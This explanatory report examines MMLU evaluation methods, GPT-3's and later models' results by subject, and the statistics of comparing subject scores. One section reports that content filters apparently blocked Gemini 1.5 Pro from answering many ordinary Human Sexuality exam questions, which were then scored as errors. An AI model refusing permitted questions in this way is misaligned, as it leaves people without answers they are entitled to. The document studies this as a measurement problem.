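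Letter scoring became impractical for many leading models because their developers offered them only through interfaces that did not reveal token probabilities. Mai and Liang therefore used generated letters when they ran 25 models on all 57 subjects for *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. Every model got the same five examples per subject, and the prompts were identical except for Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 2 required a special format for the user's and the model's turns. Claude 3 replied in full sentences despite the examples, and a strict program would have marked those replies wrong even when they were correct, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

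For 18 of the 25 models, the result was within 2 points of the developer's own figure. The largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported. All eight models that outsiders could use only through the developer's interface scored lower than reported, by 3.1 points on average, while 13 of the 17 models with downloadable weights scored higher. Developers of the closed models may have chosen prompts that suited their models, or HELM's standard prompt may have suited these models badly, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

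The choice of method could reverse a comparison. Google reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a procedure in which the model wrote out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. It compared this with the 86.4% reported for GPT-4 under the ordinary five-example method. Under that method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

Many current evaluations let the model reason first, then use a program to find the letter in its final line. This lets the model work through a calculation, but it also adds a possible source of error, because the program may not recognise how the model states its answer.

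### Missing answers counted as wrong

With generated-answer scoring, a model may also return no answer, as probably happened with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in Human Sexuality. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions in each subject for errors and compared models' HELM scores on all questions with their scores on the error-free ones. In Human Sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all questions and 94% on the error-free ones, and an earlier preview version scored 40% and 95%. The other eight models scored between 86% and 94% on all questions.

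Faulty questions cannot explain such a jump. If a share e of the questions were faulty, and Gemini got all of those wrong and 94% of the rest right, its overall score would be 0.94 × (1 − e). For that to equal 0.37, e would have to be about 0.61. Even in Virology, the subject with the most errors, the share was 0.57.

HELM's records of individual answers suggest a different cause, content blocking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* lists the answers of 71 models. On a question about how Judaism regards sexuality, 93% of the models were right. Gemini 1.5 Pro and its smaller sibling Gemini 1.5 Flash were marked wrong, but their records show no letter, while the record for OLMo-7B, which was also wrong, shows a B. Google's content filters can stop a prompt before it reaches the model, and according to Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses*, the interface then returns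 no candidate answer. HELM's developers knew of the problem in general, since Stanford CRFM's *Releases* lists improved handling of Gemini content blocking in two successive versions of the software.

So the most likely explanation is that filters blocked many of the questions and HELM counted the missing answers as errors. If Gemini got 94% of the remaining questions right, the filters must have blocked about 61% of the full set. The evidence is circumstantial, because it consists of one matching question and a known weakness of the software. Gema and colleagues also report an opposite case that blocking in HELM cannot explain. GPT-4 scored 91% on all Human Sexuality questions but only 43% on the error-free ones.

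Such a failure would barely change the overall score. A loss of 57 points in one of 57 subjects lowers the average over subjects by one point, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 82.7% on MMLU in HELM's records. In a profile of scores by subject, however, the same failure looks like a large gap in knowledge.

Whether to count a blocked answer as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing a model for a sexual health service needs to know that it often returns nothing, while someone studying what the model learned in pretraining should leave out the blocked questions. Reporting both the share of questions answered, c, and the accuracy on those questions, a, gives each of them what they need. The usual score, which counts blocked answers as errors, is c × a. For Gemini this would be 0.39 × 0.94, or 37%. The accuracy on answered questions could still overstate what the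 model knows if the filters mainly block the harder questions.

Technical failures cause the same problem. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, or rejected requests because there were too many. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed questions up to three times, then counted them as wrong if they still failed. For its own published scores, it normally repeats the run until no technical failures remain.

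### The same fact in six formats

A model's score could depend on the multiple-choice format even if the model answers every question, follows the format and links each answer to its letter. This is because a model may be able to use a fact in one kind of question but not in another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* by following individual facts through a model's training.

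They used 230 simple facts of five kinds, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play. They asked about each fact in six formats:

- completing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right option
- choosing the wrong option
- judging whether a statement is true

Each format had ten wordings, and in the multiple-choice formats the correct answer appeared in every position, which evened out any bias toward a particular letter. The main model was OLMo-3-7B, and Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 of the saved copies its developers have released from many stages of its training. They counted a fact as present in a format once the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6.

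If a model had one store of facts for all formats, a fact learned in one format should be available in the others as soon as the model can handle them. Say a model can complete "The capital of France is" at the 20th copy and is competent at multiple choice from the 35th, meaning that it has at least a quarter of the facts in that format. By then, it should also pick Paris from a list. Elhelo and colleagues could test this prediction on 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format. The fact appeared late or never in 47.9% of them. The share was 50.3% for a larger model with 32 billion parameters. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.6, the share stayed near half for the smaller model but fell to 44.7% and 33.5% for the larger one.

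Failures were more common when a model had a fact in a format that only requires recognising the answer, such as multiple choice, than in one that requires producing it, such as an open question. Facts a model had in a producing format appeared on time in other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For recognition formats the range was 3% to 42%, so recognising an answer seems to take less knowledge than producing it. Both ranges exclude cases where the other format was a true-or-false judgement, for which the rates were higher.

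Elhelo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside four other models. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of internal components that the model needed to answer. In a test on countries' official languages, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%. Results for the same fact in other formats, or for other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Accuracy fell less when the model reasoned before answering, apparently because reasoning also uses the components for other formats. The format may therefore matter less for models that write out a chain of thought.

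The experiment covers well-known facts that fit in a short sentence, while many MMLU questions require several steps of reasoning. But it gives a good reason to treat a subject score as a measure of knowledge in one format. GPT-3 scored 69% in US Foreign Policy by choosing among four given answers, and its accuracy on the same questions without options could be quite different. Weak linking makes multiple choice understate a model's knowledge, as it may have done for GPT-3. Multiple choice can also overstate the knowledge of a model that handles the format well, because the model can recognise answers it could not have produced.

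### Answer matching

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes removing the answer options. The model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the reference answer, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

The paper reports that multiple-choice scoring agrees poorly with human grading, as does grading by a language model without a reference answer. Several models change rank considerably under answer matching. Answer matching also doesn't need letters, so it avoids the problems of linking and letter bias, and it makes a lucky guess much less likely.

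Using a second model to grade answers also has drawbacks. Each answer needs a second model call, which means about 14,000 extra calls per model tested on the whole of MMLU. The grader doesn't correct errors in the reference answers. It can also make mistakes of its own, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of a second model can have a sizable effect on scores. An evaluator therefore has to use the same grader for every model and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

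Many MMLU questions also make no sense without their options. One asks which of the following is true of facial nerve palsy, and the options in Moral Scenarios combine verdicts on two separate actions. Even the question about the financial crisis becomes much vaguer, because an open answer could mention several real effects on America's reputation and still not match option A. Evaluators would have to rewrite or drop such questions, and dropping them would change what each subject covers. Multiple choice remains the practical way to compare a new model with older MMLU scores, but answer matching is better for finding out whether a model can answer without seeing options.

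### What to record

The label "five-shot MMLU" leaves most of these choices open. Even for GPQA-Diamond, which is simple to run, Epoch AI found four widely used programs with four different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. To make a subject score reproducible, an evaluator needs to record:

- the version of the test, the set of questions used and any questions left out
- the full text of the prompt, including any general instructions to the model and the worked examples in their order
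- the scoring method, with any correction for length or bias, or the rule for finding the answer in the model's text
- the exact version of the model, the company hosting it and the date of the run
- the temperature, the limit on the length of the output and the amount of reasoning allowed
- the number of runs, and how many answers were missing, blocked or cut off, with the rule for counting them
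- the grading model and its instructions, if there is one

Whoever runs the test should also keep the raw output. For a run of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Abstract Algebra, Stanford NLP's server holds separate files for the settings, the requests, the model's predictions and the results on each question. Files like these let an outsider tell an empty answer from a wrong one without running the model again.

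## GPT-3's results by subject

With five worked examples in each prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 50.4% in the social sciences, 48.8% in the "other" subjects, 40.8% in the humanities and 36.7% in STEM. Scores varied much more within each group than between groups. In STEM alone, accuracy ranged from 26% in College Chemistry to about 57% in Computer Security. Hendrycks and colleagues described GPT-3 as unusually broad but without mastery of any subject, since its score in each of the 57 subjects was below their estimate for experts.

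### The subject profile

The table below sorts the 57 subjects by GPT-3's accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues published this order as a chart and gave exact figures for only a few subjects. Most of the other figures come from *LLaMA* (2023), which compared Meta's models with GPT-3 subject by subject. Meta seems to have read its GPT-3 figures off the chart, because they are all multiples of half a point and include 34.5% for College Mathematics, which is impossible on a subject with exactly 100 questions (the original figure is 35.0%). Meta's figures seem accurate to about a point, so a subject near the edge of a band could belong in the next one.

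| GPT-3's accuracy | Subjects, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| 60–69% | US Foreign Policy, High School Psychology, Miscellaneous, Marketing |
| 55–59% | High School Government and Politics, High School Geography, Computer Security, High School World History, Management, International Law, World Religions, Jurisprudence |
| 50–54% | Human Sexuality, High School European History, High School US History, Sociology, Prehistory, Security Studies, Philosophy, Human Aging, Electrical Engineering |
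| 45–49% | Astronomy, Public Relations, High School Biology, Anatomy, Logical Fallacies, Clinical Knowledge, College Medicine, Nutrition, Business Ethics, Virology, College Computer Science, College Biology |
| 40–44% | Professional Psychology, Moral Disputes, High School Microeconomics, High School Macroeconomics, Medical Genetics |
| 35–39% | High School Computer Science, Global Facts, Conceptual Physics, Professional Medicine, College Mathematics |
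| 30–34% | Professional Law, Professional Accounting, High School Chemistry, Econometrics, Machine Learning, High School Statistics, Abstract Algebra |
| 25–29% | Elementary Mathematics, Formal Logic, High School Mathematics, High School Physics, College Physics, Moral Scenarios, College Chemistry |

GPT-3 answered at least half of the questions correctly in 21 subjects. It scored below 35% in the 14 subjects in the last two rows, or below 14% after the correction for guessing.

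### Weakness in calculation

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nine of GPT-3's ten lowest-scoring subjects are STEM subjects that emphasize mathematics or calculation. The exception is Moral Scenarios. The ten are the seven in the bottom row of the table plus Abstract Algebra, High School Statistics and Machine Learning. The nine include Formal Logic, which MMLU lists under the humanities. It still fits the pattern because it also requires working through symbols step by step.

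GPT-3 had the same weakness in the other subject groups. Its lowest score in the social sciences was in Econometrics, and its lowest in the "other" group was in Professional Accounting. Within STEM, it scored 45% to 49% in biology, anatomy and astronomy, but only about 28% in High School Physics and College Physics. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were also among the lowest for UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to GPT-3.

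Two subjects fit this pattern less well. GPT-3 got about half of the Electrical Engineering questions right, although the published example, which asks for the force on a magnetic pole, takes a formula and some arithmetic. College Chemistry had the lowest score of all, but its published example needs no arithmetic. It asks which of four statements about the lanthanides, a series of metals, is false. One example can't represent a whole subject, but a subject's name is a poor measure of how much calculation it involves. To measure the effect of calculation properly, an evaluator would have to sort the individual questions by whether they need it.

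To illustrate the problem, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 two texts to complete. One concerned PEMDAS, an acronym that American schools use to teach the order of operations in arithmetic. GPT-3 correctly expanded it as parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction. The other text was "(1 + 1) × 2 =", which GPT-3 completed with 3. The correct answer is 4, because the sum in parentheses comes first. Ignoring the parentheses and multiplying first would give 1 + 2 = 3, so GPT-3's answer is consistent with breaking the rule it had spelled out.

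Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 acquires declarative knowledge (facts) more readily than procedural knowledge (how to do something). They presented this as speculation, and two prompts can only illustrate the idea. Testing it would require many pairs of questions, one about a rule and the other about applying it. If the explanation is right, a model should often answer the question about the rule correctly and the question about applying it incorrectly, and rarely the reverse.

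### Weakness in law and moral judgement

GPT-3 also did badly in two subjects that involve almost no calculation, scoring about 34.5% in Professional Law and 26% in Moral Scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues found this weakness especially worrying.

In one Professional Law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning salesmen and trespassers to stay away. As he drives up to the house, an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The test-taker must decide whether the salesman can recover damages from the owner. The options depend on details such as whether the owner meant only to deter intruders or reasonably feared that they would harm his family, so the test-taker has to know the rule and work out which details matter.

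GPT-3 did better in other subjects related to law and ethics. It scored about 55% in both International Law and Jurisprudence, which were among its 12 best subjects. It scored about 46% in Business Ethics and slightly less in Moral Disputes, which covers debates on topics like the death penalty and freedom of speech. Unlike these subjects, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios mostly describe a situation and ask for a verdict. It would therefore be more precise to say that GPT-3 was bad at judging cases, but its knowledge of legal and ethical ideas was about average or better.

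Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to train a better law model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 additional law questions, and it scored 32.8%. When they continued its pretraining on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before fine-tuning, the score rose to 36.1%. They called this limited success and doubted that more legal text alone would solve the problem. Still, specialised training brought the small model's score slightly above that of GPT-3, which had 1,400 times as many parameters.

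### An unusual order of learning

Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that GPT-3 learns subjects in a different order from the one in which they are normally taught. It scored 47.4% in College Medicine and 35.0% in College Mathematics, but only 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics. A person with those college scores would normally find elementary arithmetic easy.

The comparison with medicine mostly reflects the weakness in calculation again, since it compares a subject with many factual questions to one with many sums. The comparison within mathematics is better evidence for an unusual order, but the gap is only 5.1 points, and it would take a separate test to tell whether that is larger than chance.

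Other fields with more than one level mostly follow the usual order. GPT-3 scored higher at the lower level in three of them:

- 33% in High School Chemistry and 26% in College Chemistry
- 48% in High School Biology and 45% in College Biology
- 61% in High School Psychology and about 44% in Professional Psychology

GPT-3 scored about the same in high school and college physics. Computer science was the only subject besides mathematics in which it scored higher at college level (46%) than at high school level (39%). The levels have no common scale of difficulty, so small gaps between them mean little.

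GPT-3 may have learned too little mathematics for its scores to show a reliable order across levels. It scored 29.9% at the elementary level, 28% at the high school level and 35.0% at the college level, which corresponds to knowing about 7%, 4% and 13% of the answers and guessing the rest. With so few answers known, a few lucky or unlucky guesses can change the order.

### Confident mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues also read questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly with high confidence. Many of the answers were plainly wrong, but many others were mistakes a person might make. One question asked how many chromosomes a human somatic cell (any body cell other than a sperm or egg cell) contains. The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. These cells have 23 pairs of chromosomes, so 23 would have been right if the question had asked about pairs. Many of the other confident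 mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions.

GPT-3 had evidently linked human cells with the number 23 but did not distinguish the number of chromosomes from the number of pairs. Accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from this kind of near miss or from complete ignorance. Near misses can even score lower than blind guesses, which are right a quarter of the time.

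Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how many mistakes they read or how many were near misses, so the example shows that such errors occur, but not how much they lowered GPT-3's score in any subject.

### What a low score leaves open

Scores by subject show where accuracy is low but not why. Some of GPT-3's low scores could plausibly come from the model, the questions or the format. GPT-3 scored about 46% in Virology, but later checks found errors in 57 of 100 sampled Virology questions, so faulty questions may explain part of the low score. In Moral Scenarios, each option combines verdicts on two actions, so a model that judges only one correctly gets no credit.

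Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether longer questions were harder. Among questions of more than 280 characters, the probability GPT-3 gave to the correct answer rose slightly with length. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain a low score in a subject with long questions, such as Professional Law. However, the check covered all subjects together, so length could still matter within one of them.

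### The same subjects in later models

If a weakness persists in better models, it is less likely to be an accident of GPT-3's training. DeepMind published complete subject tables for two later models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and scored 60.0% on MMLU. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which scored 67.6%. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on about four times as much text. Meta's *LLaMA* adds a table for LLaMA-I, a model with 65 billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions.

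| Subject | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla | LLaMA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Policy | 69% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 87.0% |
| Professional Medicine | 36% | 64.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| College Medicine | 47.4% | 60.1% | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| Professional Law | 34.5% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 54.4% |
| College Chemistry | 26% | 45.0% | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 29.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| College Mathematics | 35.0% | 37.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
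| High School Mathematics | 28% | 23.7% | 31.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstract Algebra | 30% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Formal Logic | 29% | 35.7% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| Moral Scenarios | 26% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 55.9% |
| All subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

Chinchilla improved most on GPT-3 in Professional Medicine, where it scored about 39 points higher, compared with 24 points higher on the whole test. It gained about 38 points in Sociology. It scored above 90% in four subjects: US Foreign Policy, High School Government and Politics, Sociology and International Law. College Chemistry, GPT-3's lowest subject, rose by 25 points and was no longer the lowest.

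Later models hardly improved on GPT-3 in mathematics. *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher beat GPT-3 in 55 of the 57 subjects. The two exceptions were Abstract Algebra and High School Mathematics, where smaller versions of Gopher also did better than the full model. Chinchilla scored within about 4 points of GPT-3 in three of the four mathematics subjects. It scored below Gopher in College Mathematics (by 5 points), Econometrics, Formal Logic and Moral Scenarios. Seven of GPT-3's ten lowest-scoring subjects were also among Chinchilla's ten lowest.

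Chinchilla had a higher average score than GPT-3, but its scores varied more by subject. The gap between its best and worst subjects was 61 percentage points, from 31% in Abstract Algebra to 92% in US Foreign Policy, compared with 43 points for GPT-3.

This change matters for anyone who tests a model on only a few subjects, because a selection that represents one model well can misrepresent another. Mai and Liang note that HELM Lite, a shorter counterpart to the full HELM leaderboard, uses only five: Abstract Algebra, College Chemistry, Computer Security, Econometrics and US Foreign Policy. GPT-3 averages 43.0% on these five, close to its 43.9% on the whole test. Chinchilla averages 57.7% on them, ten points below its overall score, because its weak subjects are overrepresented among the five.

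Accuracy in Professional Law rose steadily with the overall score, but Chinchilla still scored 11 points lower there than overall. In Moral Scenarios, by contrast, LLaMA-I scored 19 points higher than Chinchilla, although the two models had almost the same overall score. LLaMA-I also led by 14 points in Formal Logic. Instruction training may have helped LLaMA-I, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

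The later tables show only part of the unusual learning order claimed for GPT-3. Chinchilla and LLaMA-I both did better in Elementary Mathematics than in College Mathematics, as a person would. But College Medicine's lead over Elementary Mathematics grew from 17.5 points for GPT-3 to 25 for Chinchilla.

### The newest figures by subject

The HELM leaderboard publishes a score in each of the 57 subjects for every model it tests, but many recent studies report only MMLU totals. For example, *Check the Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on 1,000 MMLU questions, or about 18 per subject, which is too few to show how well a model does in each subject. It counts MMLU among the easier tests, along with one on grade-school science. The newest evidence on GPT-3's weak subjects therefore comes from other exams, whose scores are not directly comparable with MMLU scores.

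Mathematics used to be the hardest weakness to fix in language models, but it is now a strength. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) used high school exams to test models that can process images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 82.7% in mathematics, 71.6% in biology and 59.3% in chemistry. GPT-3 had done better in biology than in mathematics on MMLU, with about 48% in High School Biology and 28% in High School Mathematics.

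Computational mathematics also ranks near the top when models do practical work instead of answering exam questions. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at roughly 55% to 85%, in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment. They scored about 50% to 55% on business and legal tasks and less than 25% on education tasks. The paper attributes this pattern partly to training, which probably included far more practice using tools for tasks similar to programming than for other professional work.

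Newer models have largely overcome GPT-3's weakness on law exam questions. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorers on four objective Indian law exams, including exams for judges in Delhi. On average over several years, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human score on every exam, by 7.6 to 25.3 marks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to GPT-3, fell short on every exam, by 24.9 to 76.8 marks. Models score much lower on the legal tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, which suggests that legal work is still harder for them than such exams.

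The evidence on moral judgement is more limited. The HELM records published by Stanford AIMS Lab include a Moral Scenarios question in which one of the two actions is hiding diabetic children's presents until Christmas morning. The correct answer is that neither action is clearly wrong, and 65% of the models chose it. That is far above chance, but a single question is weak evidence about the whole subject.

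The most recent results, from November 2026, come from *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), which tested four models on electrical and computer engineering. All four scored 80% to 87% in subjects with mostly text questions, such as algorithm design and machine learning. Their lowest scores were in Electronics, where GPT-5 scored 72.4%, Gemini 68.4%, Grok 4 57.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 52.6%. All 38 Electronics questions include a figure, so the models may have had more trouble with reading the figures than with the electronics.

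## Which differences between subjects are larger than chance

GPT-3's accuracy varied across the 57 subjects far more than chance can explain. But most subjects have only 100 to 400 questions, so a gap of 5 or even 10 points between two subjects may be due to chance. This includes the gap in one of the comparisons behind the claim that GPT-3 learned subjects in an unusual order.

### The standard error of a subject score

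GPT-3 got 69 of the 100 US Foreign Policy questions right, and there is nothing uncertain about that count. Uncertainty comes in when an evaluator uses it to judge how well GPT-3 answers such questions in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. Another sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different score. Such scores typically miss the accuracy on the whole pool by about one standard error (SE), which for an accuracy p on n questions is

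SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For US Foreign Policy, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the 95% confidence interval is 69% ± 9 points, or about 60% to 78%.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-3's accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Policy | 100 | 69% | 4.6 points | 60–78% |
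| College Medicine | 173 | 47.4% | 3.8 points | 40–55% |
| College Mathematics | 100 | 35.0% | 4.8 points | 26–44% |
| Professional Law | 1,534 | 34.5% | 1.2 points | 32–37% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 378 | 29.9% | 2.4 points | 25–35% |
| College Chemistry | 100 | 26% | 4.4 points | 17–35% |
| Moral Scenarios | 895 | 26% | 1.5 points | 23–29% |

The interval for College Chemistry includes 25%, so GPT-3's score there is consistent with guessing. But the interval also includes 34%, the score expected if GPT-3 knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. GPT-3 had the same score in Moral Scenarios, but that subject has more questions, and its interval ends at 29%, which corresponds to knowing about 5% of the answers. The Moral Scenarios score is therefore much better evidence that GPT-3 was close to guessing.

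The formula assumes the questions are independent. If several history questions are about the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a similar effect with school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates.

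The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. With four questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so 160 questions give the same precision as 100 independent ones.

### Small question sets

Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem also affects large benchmarks made up of small parts, because each part needs its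 own interval. Most MMLU subjects have fewer than a few hundred questions.

One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table compares the two intervals for a subject with 100 questions.

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 17.4–34.6% | 18.4–35.4% |
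| 69 | 59.9–78.1% | 59.4–77.2% |
| 98 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% |
| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% |

For GPT-3's best and worst subjects, Miller's formula and the Wilson interval agree to within about a percentage point, so Miller's simpler formula is good enough. For current models, many of which score above 90% on MMLU as a whole, Miller's formula can give an interval that extends past 100%, or one that has zero width if the model gets every question right. The Wilson interval avoids both problems and is just as easy to compute with standard software.

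### Testing the learning-order claim

To compare two subjects, an evaluator needs the standard error of the gap between them:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 scored 5.1 points higher on College Mathematics than on Elementary Mathematics. The standard error of this gap is √(4.77² + 2.35²), or 5.3 points. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −5 to +16 points, so GPT-3 could well have been better at elementary mathematics. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about a third of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

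GPT-3 scored 17.5 points higher on College Medicine than on Elementary Mathematics, with a standard error of 4.5 points. The gap is 3.9 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 11,000 comparisons.

The same test applies to other fields that MMLU covers at two levels. The results are approximate because several of the scores come from reading a chart.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
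|---|---|---|---|
| College Medicine over Elementary Mathematics | 17.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| College over Elementary Mathematics | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| College over High School Computer Science | 7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| High School over College Chemistry | 7 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| High School over College Biology | 3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| High School over Professional Psychology | 17 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

Within a single field, only the psychology gap is clearly larger than chance, and GPT-3 scored higher at the lower level of psychology, as a person would. The two cases where it scored higher at college level could be due to chance. The claim of an unusual order therefore depends on comparing medicine with arithmetic, which are different fields.

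### Unevenness across all 57 subjects

If GPT-3 had the same true accuracy of 43.9% in every subject, and each subject had 100 questions, the standard error of each score would be 5.0 points. Among 57 scores, the highest and lowest would typically be about 2.3 standard errors from the average, so the scores would run from roughly 33% to 55%. GPT-3's actual scores ran from 26% to 69%. Most subjects have more than 100 questions, which makes the range expected from chance even narrower.

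The spread of all the scores also shows that GPT-3's accuracy differs between subjects by more than chance. Its 57 scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, while sampling alone would produce at most about 5. Because variances add, the true accuracies must have a standard deviation of at least √(11² − 5²), or nearly 10 points.

The highest and lowest scores still tend to be more extreme than the true accuracies, because a subject is more likely to come first out of 57 if the model also got lucky on its questions. If the true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate for US Foreign Policy is about 65%, rather than the measured 69%.

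More recent models also do better in some subjects than in others. The 2026 paper *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* reports results on the whole test for six small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. It concludes that accuracy differs so much by subject that treating all the questions as alike is misleading.

### False alarms among many comparisons

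A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of 20 cases where there is no true difference. If an evaluator compares each of 57 subjects with the overall average, and none of them truly differs, about three will appear to differ. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or 95%. Comparing every subject with every other takes 1,596 tests and would produce about 80 false alarms if no subjects truly differed.

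For example, *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports 72 tests of whether fine-tuning changed models' scores on small sets of questions. Five had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce three or four, so the paper does not treat the five as discoveries.

There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% level by the number of tests and applies the result to every p-value.
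- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** also sorts them, but finds the largest p-value that is no more than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its place in the order. That result and all those before it pass.

Suppose five subject comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Three remain significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

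Holm and Bonferroni limit the chance of even one false alarm. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) explains that Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable choice for listing subjects to investigate. Holm is better when a single false claim would be a serious problem, and it is never less sensitive than Bonferroni.

Strict corrections also miss real differences, especially in small subjects. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations with right-or-wrong scores. With 100 questions, Holm's method gave at least one false alarm in 2.6% of runs, about half the rate it allows. Across all simulation settings, it had only about a 22% chance of detecting the best option.

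GPT-3's highest and lowest subject scores differ from its average by more than chance would explain, even after a Bonferroni correction for testing 57 subjects. With this correction, a subject's score must differ from the average by 3.3 standard errors, or about 16.5 points if the subject has 100 questions. GPT-3 scored 25 points above its average on US Foreign Policy and 18 points below it on College Chemistry.

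Whether the gap between College Medicine and Elementary Mathematics is larger than chance would explain depends on how many comparisons it was picked from. The gap is 3.9 standard errors wide, which falls just short of the 4.2 needed if it was picked from all 1,596 pairs of subjects, but easily exceeds the 3.3 needed if it was picked from only the 56 pairs that include Elementary Mathematics. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by writing down the comparisons before looking at the scores.

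### Two models on the same questions

Two subjects have different questions, but two models can answer the same ones. This allows a more sensitive comparison, because a hard question usually lowers both scores and so has little effect on the gap. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions in one subject, with these invented results:

- both right: 45
- only A right: 15
- only B right: 5
- both wrong: 35

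In this example, model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% on the same 100 questions. If the evaluator knows only the two scores, the standard error of the gap is 7.0 points, so a 10-point gap isn't significant. With the individual answers, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which sets aside the 80 questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Of the other 20, A got 15 right and B got 5. If the models were equally good, each of these 20 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 4.1%, so the difference is significant. Pairing the answers reduces the standard error of the gap from 7.0 points to 4.4.

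Pairing helps by a similar amount in real comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that unpaired tests typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as paired ones. Even so, MMLU-Pro's full set of questions was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. The number of pairs it could not reliably separate rose to six when Kotawala allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject.

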